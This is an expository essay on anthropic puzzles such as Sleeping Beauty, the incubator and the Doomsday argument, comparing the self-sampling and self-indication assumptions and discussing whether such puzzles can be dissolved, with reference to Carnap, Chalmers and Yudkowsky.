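# Dissolving anthropic puzzles and what it would require

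## The puzzles and the two ways of ending them

Anthropic puzzles are problems about what to believe, or what to do, when you are unsure which observer in the world you are or which moment of your life it is. In some of them, the fact that you exist at all might also be evidence about what the world is like. The puzzles belong to epistemology and decision theory, but their name comes from the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 for advice on how to reason from data that we have only because we are here to collect them. Bostrom (2002), in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, points out that the reasoning has nothing in particular to do with human beings, and that Carter regrets the word "anthropic".

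One fairly simple puzzle is whether intelligent life evolves easily on planets like Earth. We can't tell from the fact that it evolved here. If such life is extremely rare but has appeared somewhere, the beings who wonder about it still live on one of the few planets where it appeared, so they observe the same thing we do. Such puzzles are harder when the rival hypotheses also differ in how many observers there are. Two small thought experiments isolate that difficulty with a single coin.

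### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty exactly what they are going to do, and then they put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep, and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her, and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? (A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is three times as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.75 in rain.)

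Elga introduced the problem to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, had given it its name. Piccione and Rubinstein had published a version in 1997, in which they gave reasons for two different answers and declined to choose between them. Most later writers have chosen one. Those who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and those who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

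The argument for 1/2 starts from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which was 1/2 because the coin is fair. She also knew then that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and has no reason to change her credence. *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (Winkler 2017), a mathematician's survey of the literature, records a second argument for 1/2. If Beauty is certain on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, she should already have that credence, but a credence of 1/3 on Sunday would be absurd.

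The case for 1/3 rests on imagining the experiment repeated. In 100 runs, about 50 tosses land heads and lead to one waking each, and about 50 land tails and lead to two each. That makes about 150 wakings, about 50 of them after heads. Beauty can't tell the wakings apart, so she should think it 1/3 likely that this one follows heads. Halfers answer that she should count tosses instead, because asking her twice after tails doesn't make a fair coin land tails more often.

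Elga, a thirder, gives a separate derivation of 1/3 that does not depend on repetition. He agrees with halfers that Beauty learns nothing on waking, in the sense that she rules out no possible way for the world to be that she had not already ruled out. But he argues that the date is now relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 conditional on today being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday, since she wakes on Tuesday only after tails. Her overall credence in heads is a weighted average of the two, so it must be below 1/2 if she gives Tuesday any weight.

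A halfer who wants to resist has to explain what Beauty should believe when she learns that it is Monday. Suppose she considers the two tails-wakings equally likely. Suppose also that when the researchers tell her the day, she updates in the ordinary way, by eliminating the possibilities the news excludes and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The two positions then lead to the following probabilities.

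| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The halfer's 2/3 is uncomfortable. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday in either case, so they could put off the toss until Monday night, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. David Lewis, the first philosopher to answer Elga, accepted this consequence. Other halfers, known as double halfers, keep the credence at 1/2 before and after she learns that it is Monday, which requires them to amend the ordinary rule of updating. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes the debate as a clash of three intuitions that are compatible in pairs but not all together: that heads should get 1/2 on waking, that it should get 1/2 on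 learning that it is Monday, and that the usual rule takes her from one to the other.

The puzzle arises even without an exotic drug. Winkler retells it with a sleeping pill that lets half its users sleep through the night, while the other half wake once in the dark and have forgotten it by morning. Charlie has taken the pill and wakes behind blackout shades, not knowing whether it is night or morning. A thirder says Charlie's credence that the pill worked should be 1/3 until he raises the shades, then rise to 1/2 if he sees the sun or drop to 0 if he sees the dark. A double halfer says seeing the sun should not change Charlie's credence.

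### The incubator

Beauty fell asleep on Sunday with a sensible credence in heads, and halfers argue largely by asking why she should give it up. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, describes a case in which the subject has no earlier credence to keep. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. In Armstrong's version, the machine creates one person in a room if the coin lands heads, and two people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. (Bostrom's version reverses heads and tails.) Everyone the machine creates knows how it works. You find yourself in one of the rooms. What should your credence in heads be?

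A halfer can no longer argue that nothing has happened since Sunday to change your mind, because there was no Sunday and you did not exist earlier. A halfer can still appeal to the coin. You know that its chance of landing heads was 1/2, and a known chance normally settles your credence unless you have other relevant information. But the fact that you exist may be such information. Two people are created on tails and only one on heads, so one might think that you were twice as likely to exist if the coin landed tails. Bostrom states this argument but rejects it. It does sound odd, as though possible people were already there and some were then selected to exist. But it is harder to dismiss here than in Beauty's case, because she was sure from the start that she would wake.

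Bostrom then turns on the lights. The person in the first room has a black beard however the coin lands, and the person in the second room, who exists only on tails, has a white one. You see that yours is black. Bostrom argues that if you might have had a white beard, you can't coherently give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after the lights come on. A white beard would have proved tails, so a black one must make heads at least a little more likely. If you began at 1/2, you should now be at 2/3, and if you began at 1/3, you should now be at 1/2. These are the same figures as in the table, with the black beard in place of Monday.

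The missing past also matters for action. On Sunday, Beauty could decide how to act each time she wakes, and the woman who wakes on Tuesday is arguably the same one who woke on Monday. The people in the incubator had nobody to decide in advance how they would act, and they have no obvious reason to care about each other. Armstrong thinks it is not obvious that even Monday's Beauty would give up one chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three, and even less obvious that one newly created person would do so for another.

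### Being lost in a world one knows

Beauty and the incubator's people face self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. It can persist even when one knows everything about what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher John Perry. An amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the building, but however much he reads, he still doesn't know that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on floor six.

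Reasoning as if one were a random sample of observers is often harmless. Bostrom imagines a dungeon of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten are painted red. A prisoner who knows this and nothing else relevant should have a credence of 0.9 that his cell is blue. Most people agree, partly because the number of prisoners is fixed, whereas in the incubator case the number of people depends on the coin toss.

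Philosophers describe such cases using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked person and a marked time. Beauty's problem has two possible worlds, one for each face of the coin, but three centred worlds, because the tails world has one centre on Monday and another on Tuesday. Armstrong traces the two answers to the order in which Beauty divides her belief. If she first divides it between the possible worlds and then between the centres within each, heads and tails each get 1/2, and the two tails centres share their half. If she starts by asking which waking this is, she divides her belief equally among the three centres, and heads gets 1/3.

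A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. In Winkler's bet, for example, you lose $3 if a fair coin lands heads and gain $2 if it lands tails. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, a single bet has an expected utility of (1/2)(−3) + (1/2)(2) = −0.5, so you should refuse it. But if the researchers offer Beauty the bet every time she wakes and she always accepts, she loses $3 once if the coin lands heads and gains $2 twice if it lands tails. People who use bets to argue about Beauty disagree largely about how to interpret this difference.

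### Resolving and dissolving

In 2017 Winkler estimated that there were about a hundred articles on Sleeping Beauty, and the literature has kept growing. Ackermans (2026) reports in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions are thirder, and that halfers are split between Lewis's followers and double halfers. A dispute like this might end in two quite different ways.

One way to end an anthropic puzzle is to resolve it, which means accepting the question as asked and arguing for one answer. Since everybody agrees that the coin is fair, the argument is over a measure, a rule that assigns weights to the possible observers or moments you might be. The two best known, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, yield 1/2 and 1/3 for Beauty. Ackermans offers a new argument of this kind. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, whichever way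 the coin lands. While she dreams, nothing about her state depends on the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. She also has no reason to favour one day over the other, so each of the four combinations of coin and day gets 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves three equally likely possibilities and a credence of 1/3 in heads. A halfer may object that a Beauty who reasons in her sleep is in a different situation from one who doesn't. Ackermans replies that a halfer who objects this way must give up the view that evidence alone constrains what it is rational to believe. Both sides assume that there is a credence Beauty ought to have.

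The other way to end a puzzle is to dissolve it, by showing that it combines several questions or contains no real question, so that no dispute remains once the terms are clear. The standard example is a tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. Anna insists that it makes a sound and Ben insists that it doesn't. By "sound", Anna means vibration in the air and Ben means the experience of hearing. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard anything, so they have nothing left to disagree about, and neither could propose an observation that would show the other to be wrong. The two meanings are easy to confuse because vibration and hearing occur together almost every time people use the word.

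Halfers and thirders are much like Anna and Ben. They agree that about 50 of the 100 tosses land heads, and that about 50 of the 150 wakings follow heads. Perhaps "the probability of heads" means the fraction of tosses that land heads to a halfer, and the fraction of wakings that follow heads to a thirder. People may not have needed to choose between these meanings before, because in ordinary life one observer sees each toss once. Winkler calls someone a "dualist" if they think either answer can be correct, depending on how one interprets or phrases the question, and an "objector" if they think nobody can pose the problem well enough for it to have an answer. Armstrong goes further, arguing that we shouldn't use probability in such cases and should ask only what Beauty should choose.

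The comparison with the tree may not hold. Anna and Ben lose nothing if they stop using the word "sound", but Beauty, lying awake, apparently still has to have some degree of confidence that the coin landed heads. A thirder can say that the question was always about this confidence and not about either fraction. Winkler makes a related objection to one attempt to separate "the coin associated with this experiment" from "the coin associated with this awakening", which is that most mathematicians would not accept that equivalent events can have different probabilities. To dissolve the puzzle, one therefore has to explain what Beauty's confidence is, or what it is for, in a way that leaves no further question about how confident she should be.

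The answer matters beyond the sleep experiment. According to the Doomsday argument, which Carter originated, we should treat each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, and we have therefore underestimated the probability of fairly early extinction. In cosmology, a rule that favours worlds with more observers tends to favour a large universe over a small one, and *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) considers the extreme case of an infinite universe. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) argues that a man who learns of a duplicate of himself should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is the original. Similar reasoning would trouble anyone who came to believe that computers were running simulated minds with experiences just like their own.

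## What it takes to dissolve a question

Anyone can say that a hard question is confused, so a claim to have dissolved a puzzle needs testing. The methods for testing it come from work on other questions, such as whether the physical world is real and whether we have free will.

### Carnap's pseudo-questions

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that thought much of traditional metaphysics meaningless. In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), he held that a statement has meaning only if we can conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial, even if we don't know how to get that experience. "There is a shade of red whose sight causes terror" meets this criterion because we can describe what seeing such a shade would be like, though we have no idea where to find one. "This triangle is virtuous" doesn't meet it, because we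 can't conceive of any experience that would support the statement or its denial.

Carnap then imagines two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. One is a realist, who believes that physical things exist in their own right, and the other is an idealist, who believes that only perceptions and other conscious processes do. They return agreeing about the mountain's position, shape and height, and disagree only about whether it is also "real". Neither suggests an experiment that would settle the matter, and Carnap concludes that neither claim is true or false.

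Carnap's criterion is too strong to rely on alone. Halfers and thirders look like the two geographers, since even a complete record of the sleep experiment would not show which credence was right. But this is true of any claim about how confident someone ought to be. Two people can agree that a coin is fair and on how every toss came out, yet disagree about whether it was reasonable to be certain of heads beforehand, and few would call that disagreement meaningless. The criterion also gives an implausible result about other minds. Carnap concluded from it that "A is joyful" has no theoretical content beyond a description of A's expressions and behaviour.

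Carnap (1950) later asked, in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, what people in such disputes might be disagreeing about, if not facts. He introduced the linguistic framework, a way of talking about some kind of thing, with rules for using the words and testing claims made with them. The number words and the rules of arithmetic make up one framework. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, which we answer by following the framework's rules. "Are there numbers?" is trivial as an internal question, since five is a number. Philosophers who argue about it say they mean a different question, one that comes before we accept the framework.

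Carnap calls this an external question. He says that its proponents have never explained what evidence would bear on it, and that until they do, we may suspect it is a pseudo-question, meaning a practical question in the form of a theoretical one. The practical question of whether to talk this way is legitimate, but its answer is a matter of degree and depends on how well the language serves our purposes.

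One could treat anthropic measures the same way. If we agree to weight each of Beauty's possible wakings equally, the probability of heads is 1/3, and that is an internal result. Which weighting is correct would then be an external question, and a follower of Carnap would ask which weighting is more useful, and for what.

This treatment relies on a distinction that many philosophers reject. W. V. Quine held that there is no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting an assertion made in it. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports a consensus, due largely to Quine, that the distinction was refuted long ago, but argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. The meaning of "framework" is also unsettled. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses an influential reading by Matti Eklund, on which a framework is just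 a natural language such as English. If that reading is right, halfers and thirders who argue in English share a framework, so their dispute is presumably internal.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a method that does not depend on frameworks. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answers that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

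Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. People often can't define the words they use, so rather than rely on definitions, he bans the word, along with any agreed synonyms, and asks the parties to state at least part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself verbal, the original dispute had some substance. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

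When the parties to a dispute define a word differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own label. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. The two philosophers may still disagree about whether anyone without freedom₂ can be morally responsible, in which case their dispute is substantive. Or they may agree about how much responsibility goes with each, in which case their dispute is only about the word "freedom". So the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. Showing that one halfer and one thirder are having a verbal dispute therefore does not dissolve the puzzle for everyone else.

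People often reply that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers thinks that once they agree about everything else, only a question of usage remains. This can be true even when money depends on the answer. If someone offers a prize on condition that the man goes round the squirrel, the judges can award it by finding out what the words mean, without watching the squirrel any further. A dispute about the exact position of a particle would normally be pointless too, but if an asteroid's path depended on it, studying language would not help settle it.

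### Disputes that survive the ban

An important exception is what Chalmers calls a bedrock dispute, in which the concept at issue is so basic that no simpler terms can express the disagreement. Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If we ban the word "conscious", one of them will say that the mouse has experiences, or that there is something it is like to be a mouse. If we ban those phrases too, neither has anything left to say. Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to conclude that they were only arguing about a word, because the concept of consciousness may be too basic to express in other terms.

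Philosophers disagree about which disputes are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers disagrees, but admits he has no foolproof way to decide such cases. One sign of a bedrock concept is that it keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts but resists analysis itself. He also thinks people can only rarely claim that a dispute is bedrock. For example, if two people disagree about whether an object is a car but agree about everything else concerning it, they are disagreeing about the word "car".

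Chalmers's tentative list of bedrock concepts includes some epistemic "oughts", which concern what one ought to believe, and possibly "I" and "now". Beauty's question uses all of these, since she asks how confident she ought to be during a waking she can identify only as the one happening to her now. If halfers and thirders can't express their disagreement once we ban the word "probability", the reason may be that they disagree about something that involves bedrock concepts.

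### Explaining why there seemed to be a question

You can accept every step of a proof that a question is meaningless and still feel that there is something you want to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *Dissolving the Question* (2008) that you haven't finished at that point. People think they have free will, and a proof that the idea makes no sense doesn't explain why they think so. His post *Righting a Wrong Question*, from the same year, suggests replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", which must have an answer whether or not free will exists.

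Yudkowsky's example of a complete explanation is about why people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it. He pictures the mind, metaphorically, as a network in which outer units represent things one could find out, such as whether the air vibrated, and connect to a central unit for "sound". The central unit is a useful computational shortcut, but even when every outer unit has a known value, the network still has to set the central one on or off. He suggests this is why we go on wondering whether the tree really made a sound. He contrasts this explanation with the theory that we evolved to argue about words because people who conceded lost status, which might explain why we have the confusion but not how it works.

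Yudkowsky treats any lingering dissatisfaction as a sign that the question has not been dissolved. This seems too strict. A straight stick half in water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction, and a question might still feel open to someone who understands exactly why it feels that way. It is safer to require an explanation of the feeling than to require that the feeling go away, but an explanation is not enough by itself. A psychologist could perhaps describe, step by step, how people come to believe that there are trees, but this would not show that there are no trees.

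### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests for a proposed dissolution:

1. *Agreement*: the parties agree once they stop using the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. *Replacement*: for every purpose that people had in asking the old question, there is a clearer question that serves it.
3. *No hidden choice*: people can answer the replacement questions without making a choice equivalent to the one in dispute. In an anthropic puzzle, that is usually the choice of a measure.
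4. *Explanation*: someone can explain why there seemed to be a single question.

Agreement comes from Chalmers, and Carnap's geographers are an early example of it. Explanation comes from Yudkowsky. Replacement extends Chalmers's advice to ask what roles we want belief or meaning to play, and then find out what can play them, instead of asking what belief or meaning really is. Chalmers does not require a replacement for every role. That requirement and the test for a hidden choice are new here.

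Anthropic puzzles need the added test because it is easy to reintroduce a measure under another name. Someone might replace "How confident should Beauty be that the coin landed heads?" with "How surprised should she be to learn that it did?" A halfer and a thirder will disagree about her surprise for the same reasons they disagreed about her confidence. Chalmers's ban on synonyms would probably catch this example, but others are less obvious. For instance, a bet that Beauty makes at every waking counts tails twice, which may be the thirder's measure expressed in money.

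James's squirrel passes all four tests. Without the phrase "go round", the parties agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment and which way each was facing. They can ask whether a rope trailing behind the man would have encircled the squirrel, or whether he ever saw its back, without first deciding what going round really is. The illusion is also easy to explain, because when we walk round something that keeps still, like a statue, we pass north, east, south and west of it and also see its front, sides and back, so we rarely need to say which of these we mean.

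Now take a dispute about a promise. A dying man leaves a woman his savings, and she promises to spend them on a monument to him. Later she learns that the money would pay for an operation to save a child's life. Her brother says the right thing is to build the monument, because she promised, but her sister says it is to pay for the operation, because that does the most good. The brother and sister agree about what she promised, what each choice would cost and what would happen afterwards.

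We could try to dissolve the question of what is right by letting right₁ mean "keeps the promise" and right₂ mean "has the best results". The brother and sister agree that the monument is right₁ and the operation is right₂. If we also ban "ought", "should" and other moral words, they may be unable to state any remaining disagreement, so the case appears to pass the test of agreement. We can even explain why one word seemed to cover both ideas, since keeping promises usually does good. But the woman asked what was right because she had to decide what to do with the money. Any replacement question that serves this purpose requires her to choose between the promise and the child, which is what her brother and sister were arguing about.

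The dispute therefore fails the test for a hidden choice, though this doesn't prove that one of the siblings is correct. Some philosophers hold that moral disputes between people who agree on all the other facts come down to whose preferences are at issue. Even on that view, the woman still has to choose, and distinguishing two senses of "right" doesn't help her do so.

### Whether dissolving a question is a way of avoiding it

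The main objection to dissolving a question is that declaring it empty can be a way of avoiding it. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, observes that philosophers readily talk about merely verbal disputes, usually without much explicit reflection on what these are. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if the diagnosis is correct, the dispute should be declared over. If it is wrong, people will stop working on a real problem. Someone who has spent years on Sleeping Beauty without finding a good answer also has an obvious motive for deciding that there isn't one.

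The reply is that the tests make avoidance hard to hide, because anyone who calls a question empty must still offer a replacement to everyone who had a use for it and explain why it seemed to make sense. Yudkowsky shares the worry about stopping too early. He sets an exercise on free will in which readers must describe the mental process that produces the question and may not simply argue that it is ill-posed.

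A critic can still say that the list of purposes is incomplete, because people also wanted to know the answer to the original question. This complaint would defeat every dissolution, including the one for the squirrel, unless the critic has to support it. It seems fair to ask the critic either to restate what remains unknown in other words or to argue that the disputed concept is bedrock. Someone who still wants to know whether the man really went round the squirrel can do neither, but a thirder may be able to argue that the concept of what Beauty ought to believe is bedrock, because no simpler words can express it.

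## Settling the puzzles by choosing a measure

Even if a thirder is right that Beauty's question can't be expressed in simpler words, it still needs an answer, and the usual way to get one is to choose a measure. You start with ordinary probabilities for the possible worlds, ignoring the fact that you are in one of them. You then spread weight over the observers in each world, and most of the dispute is about how to do this. Finally, you remove every observer whose evidence differs from yours and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

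### Two ways to spread the weight

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers of your kind who actually exist. The observers in a world share its probability equally, so each gets less when there are more of them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you favour worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. Each such observer gets the whole probability of their world, and you then rescale the probabilities so they sum to one.

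Let P(w) be the ordinary probability of a world w, N(w) the number of observers in it, and n(w) the number of those who have exactly your evidence. The two rules are then:

- SSA: your credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w) / N(w).
- SIA: your credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w).

In the incubator case, heads produces one person, in Room 1, and tails produces two, in Rooms 1 and 2. Under SSA, the person on heads gets a weight of 1/2 and the two people on tails get 1/4 each, so your credence in heads is 1/2. Under SIA, all three get 1/2, which rescales to 1/3 each, so your credence in heads is 1/3.

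Now you learn that you are in Room 1, which rules out your being the person in Room 2. SSA leaves a weight of 1/2 on heads and 1/4 on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 2/3. SIA leaves equal weights, so the probability of heads rises to 1/2. Each rule therefore matches the known chance of the coin at only one of the two stages.

*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* states SIA slightly differently, as a premise added to SSA. You multiply each world's probability by its number of observers, then divide the result among those observers. The number of observers cancels, which leaves the second formula above.

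Both rules treat observers within a single world alike, so a principle of equal treatment for those observers can't decide between the rules. Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on such a principle, that Beauty should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends his reasoning and applies it to a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time. On learning that it is Monday, Beauty should be 1/4 confident of heads, so tails-and-Monday is three times as likely as heads-and-Monday. Tails-and-Tuesday is just as likely as tails-and-Monday, so her credence in heads before she learns the day should be 1/7. SIA gives the same figure. A follower of SSA also gives the two tails wakings equal weight, 3/8 each, but keeps 1/4 for heads before Beauty learns the day. The follower rejects Elga's other premise, that she should be 1/4 confident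 of heads after learning that it is Monday.

### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

The two rules have more alarming consequences when the hypotheses concern the whole human race or the universe. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, works through the Doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be 10¹¹ humans in all, because we soon destroy ourselves, or 10¹⁴, because we colonise the galaxy. You also know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human born.

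Under either hypothesis, exactly one person has your birth rank, so n(w) is 1. Under SSA, you divide n(w) by the total population, which makes the short future a thousand times more probable than the long one. Your credence in colonising the galaxy falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000, though you have learned nothing about weapons, asteroids or spaceflight. Under SIA, your credence stays at 1/2.

Some philosophers, notably John Leslie, accept the shift. Neal thinks it absurd, and his examples are hard to dismiss. In one, archaeologists discover that an extra 100 billion people lived in prehistoric China. This raises your birth rank and also raises the smaller of the two possible totals, to perhaps 200 billion, so the odds of our colonising the galaxy double. In another, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on an island on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact, so you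 will be the last human to die. By the same reasoning, run backwards, you should begin to suspect that far fewer people have lived than the history books report.

SIA avoids these problems but has its own, which Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other implies about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them that further experiments are unnecessary, because the first theory is already a trillion times more likely. If they run an experiment anyway and it favours the second theory by a million to one, she will still be a million to one confident in the first.

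Neal argues that this is less absurd than it looks, at least when the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only over how densely observers fill it. His example is Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like Earth form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of the stars, and the rival theory is that such planets form everywhere. Under SIA, the odds start at ten to one against Marochnik's theory because it implies fewer observers. They return to even when you learn that the Sun lies in the zone, since this was certain under his theory but had a probability of only 1/10 under the rival. Under SSA, the odds start even, and the same finding moves them to ten to one in his favour.

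Even odds seem right here. If you find a certain fish in a nearby lake that happens to be acidic, you haven't learned whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes. You would have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. Still, a factor of ten is easier to accept than a factor of a trillion, and Neal draws no clear conclusion about theories that disagree about the size of the universe. SIA also infinitely favors a universe with infinitely many people in your situation, which even those who side with the philosopher may find excessive.

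The choice between SIA and SSA can also affect what we believe about the actual universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe, but searches have found no sign of anyone else. On this argument, anyone who keeps SIA has to suppose that something suppresses observers, which tacitly supports the paper's model of destructive "infections". Someone who prefers SSA doesn't have this reason to believe in them.

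### Who counts as an observer

SSA also requires you to choose a reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. The choice makes no difference when every hypothesis implies the same number of observers. For example, if ten of the ninety blue cells in Bostrom's dungeon hold polar bears, a prisoner knows he is not a bear, so his credence that his cell is blue is 80/90 whether or not bears belong to his class.

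The choice of reference class does matter in the incubator. Suppose the machine always puts a person in Room 1, and on tails it also puts something in Room 2. You know that you are the person in Room 1. If Room 2 would hold another person, SSA gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it would hold a rock, the probability is 1/2, because you could not have found yourself to be a rock. Bostrom admits that the case is harder with a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. Your confidence in heads then depends on whether the creature in Room 2 would be sufficiently like you.

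Neal shows that the choice of reference class can even turn a halfer into a thirder. He adds a Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands, erasing his memory in between. If Beauty's class contains only her own wakings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it also contains the Prince's, one of the three wakings is hers if the coin lands heads and two of the four are hers if it lands tails, so the probability of heads is 2/5. If it contains the wakings of every human being, the probability of heads is very nearly 1/3.

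The Prince is also a problem for the narrowest of these classes. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since she is awake on only one of his two days if the coin landed heads and on both if it landed tails. Beauty has the same information he does, so if she answers 1/2, they disagree even though neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning. They agree if they share a class, but then her answer is no longer 1/2.

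Bostrom came to think that the reference class should vary with the moment at which one reasons. *Observation Selection Theory* puts people who know which room they are in and people who don't yet know in different classes. Your credence in heads is then 1/2 both before and after you learn that you are in Room 1, a combination he had earlier called incoherent. He defends it by arguing that when you find out, you gain a fact but also stop being a person who doesn't know, so your later credence need not come from your earlier one by ordinary updating. The Doomsday shift also disappears, provided that people in the far future differ enough from us to fall outside our class.

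This freedom has limits. Bostrom rejects the smallest possible class, which contains only moments indistinguishable from one's own, using a case with two equally probable theories. Both imply that there are three rooms. On the first theory, two of the occupants have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the second it is the other way round. Seeing that your own beard is black should favour the first theory by two to one, but with the smallest class it favours neither, because everyone in that class has a black beard on both theories.

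Bostrom suspects that some choice of reference class will always remain between the smallest class and the largest. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he proposes that an argument is scientifically respectable if it works for every class a reasonable person could use, and the Doomsday argument fails this standard. He compares choosing a class to choosing ordinary prior probabilities, which reasonable people also disagree about. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses what you believe about the world. He argues that deciding whether our descendants with computers in their brains count as human is at most an ethical judgement, and should not affect whether you expect them to reach other stars.

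### Conditioning on everything you remember

SIA doesn't require choosing a reference class, because the size of the class cancels as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence. Neal nevertheless thinks both assumptions are ad hoc, and he proposes to derive the answers from the widely accepted principle that you should use all your evidence. You normally ignore irrelevant facts, such as the name of your kindergarten teacher, but including them does no harm. In puzzles where nobody is sure what is relevant, you should include everything. You then ask how probable it is under each hypothesis that *someone* has exactly your memories. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning, because it doesn't use the further fact that this person is you.

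When Beauty wakes, she might notice a fly walking up the wall, her heart beats at a certain rate, and her thoughts wander in a certain way. Let p be the chance that a given waking has exactly these features. On heads she wakes once, so the chance of such a waking is p. On tails she wakes twice, so if the wakings are independent, the chance that at least one has these features is 2p − p². Her credence in heads should therefore be p / (3p − p²) = 1/(3 − p), which is about 1/3 because p is tiny in any realistic version of the experiment.

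The formula also shows that the argument depends on the two wakings being different. If they were identical, p would be 1 and Beauty should answer 1/2. Neal replies that perfectly identical wakings are a fantasy and that we should distrust intuitions about them. But it is odd that the fly should matter, since she would also have reached 1/3 if it had been walking down the wall, and she knew on Sunday that she would notice something.

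His best case for 1/3 may be an example without drugs or copies, in which a sailor has a woman in each of two ports and both women want a child by him. He tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each of them, and on heads he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother's chance of having his child was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so she should now be 1/3 confident of heads, and it would be strange for you to disagree with her. This seems right, but in the incubator case there is no mother, or anyone else who existed beforehand and might or might not have had a child. Halfers and thirders were arguing about whether your own existence can serve as evidence in the same way.

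Full non-indexical conditioning also brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. The more observers a theory implies, the more likely it is that one of them has your memories, so the method favors theories with more observers. This preference levels off only in a universe so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists. Neal estimates that such a universe would be unimaginably larger than the part we can see.

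### Putting the sampling back

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply Neal's term by another. If Alice is the person reasoning, they ask how likely it is that she exists *and* that a random draw from all existing observers would select her. Neal had considered this and rejected it because it seemed to him to require that each person have some mysterious "essence" beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues say that it requires neither essences nor an actual lottery. A professor writing a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories would be unable to predict which of the universe's N observers will use it, and the "draw" refers only to that ignorance.

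They illustrate the method with Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and that the USA exists, but she doesn't know either country's population. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the first term is ε times the population of Wales. The second is 1 divided by the two countries' combined population. Their product is proportional to f, the fraction of the combined population that is Welsh.

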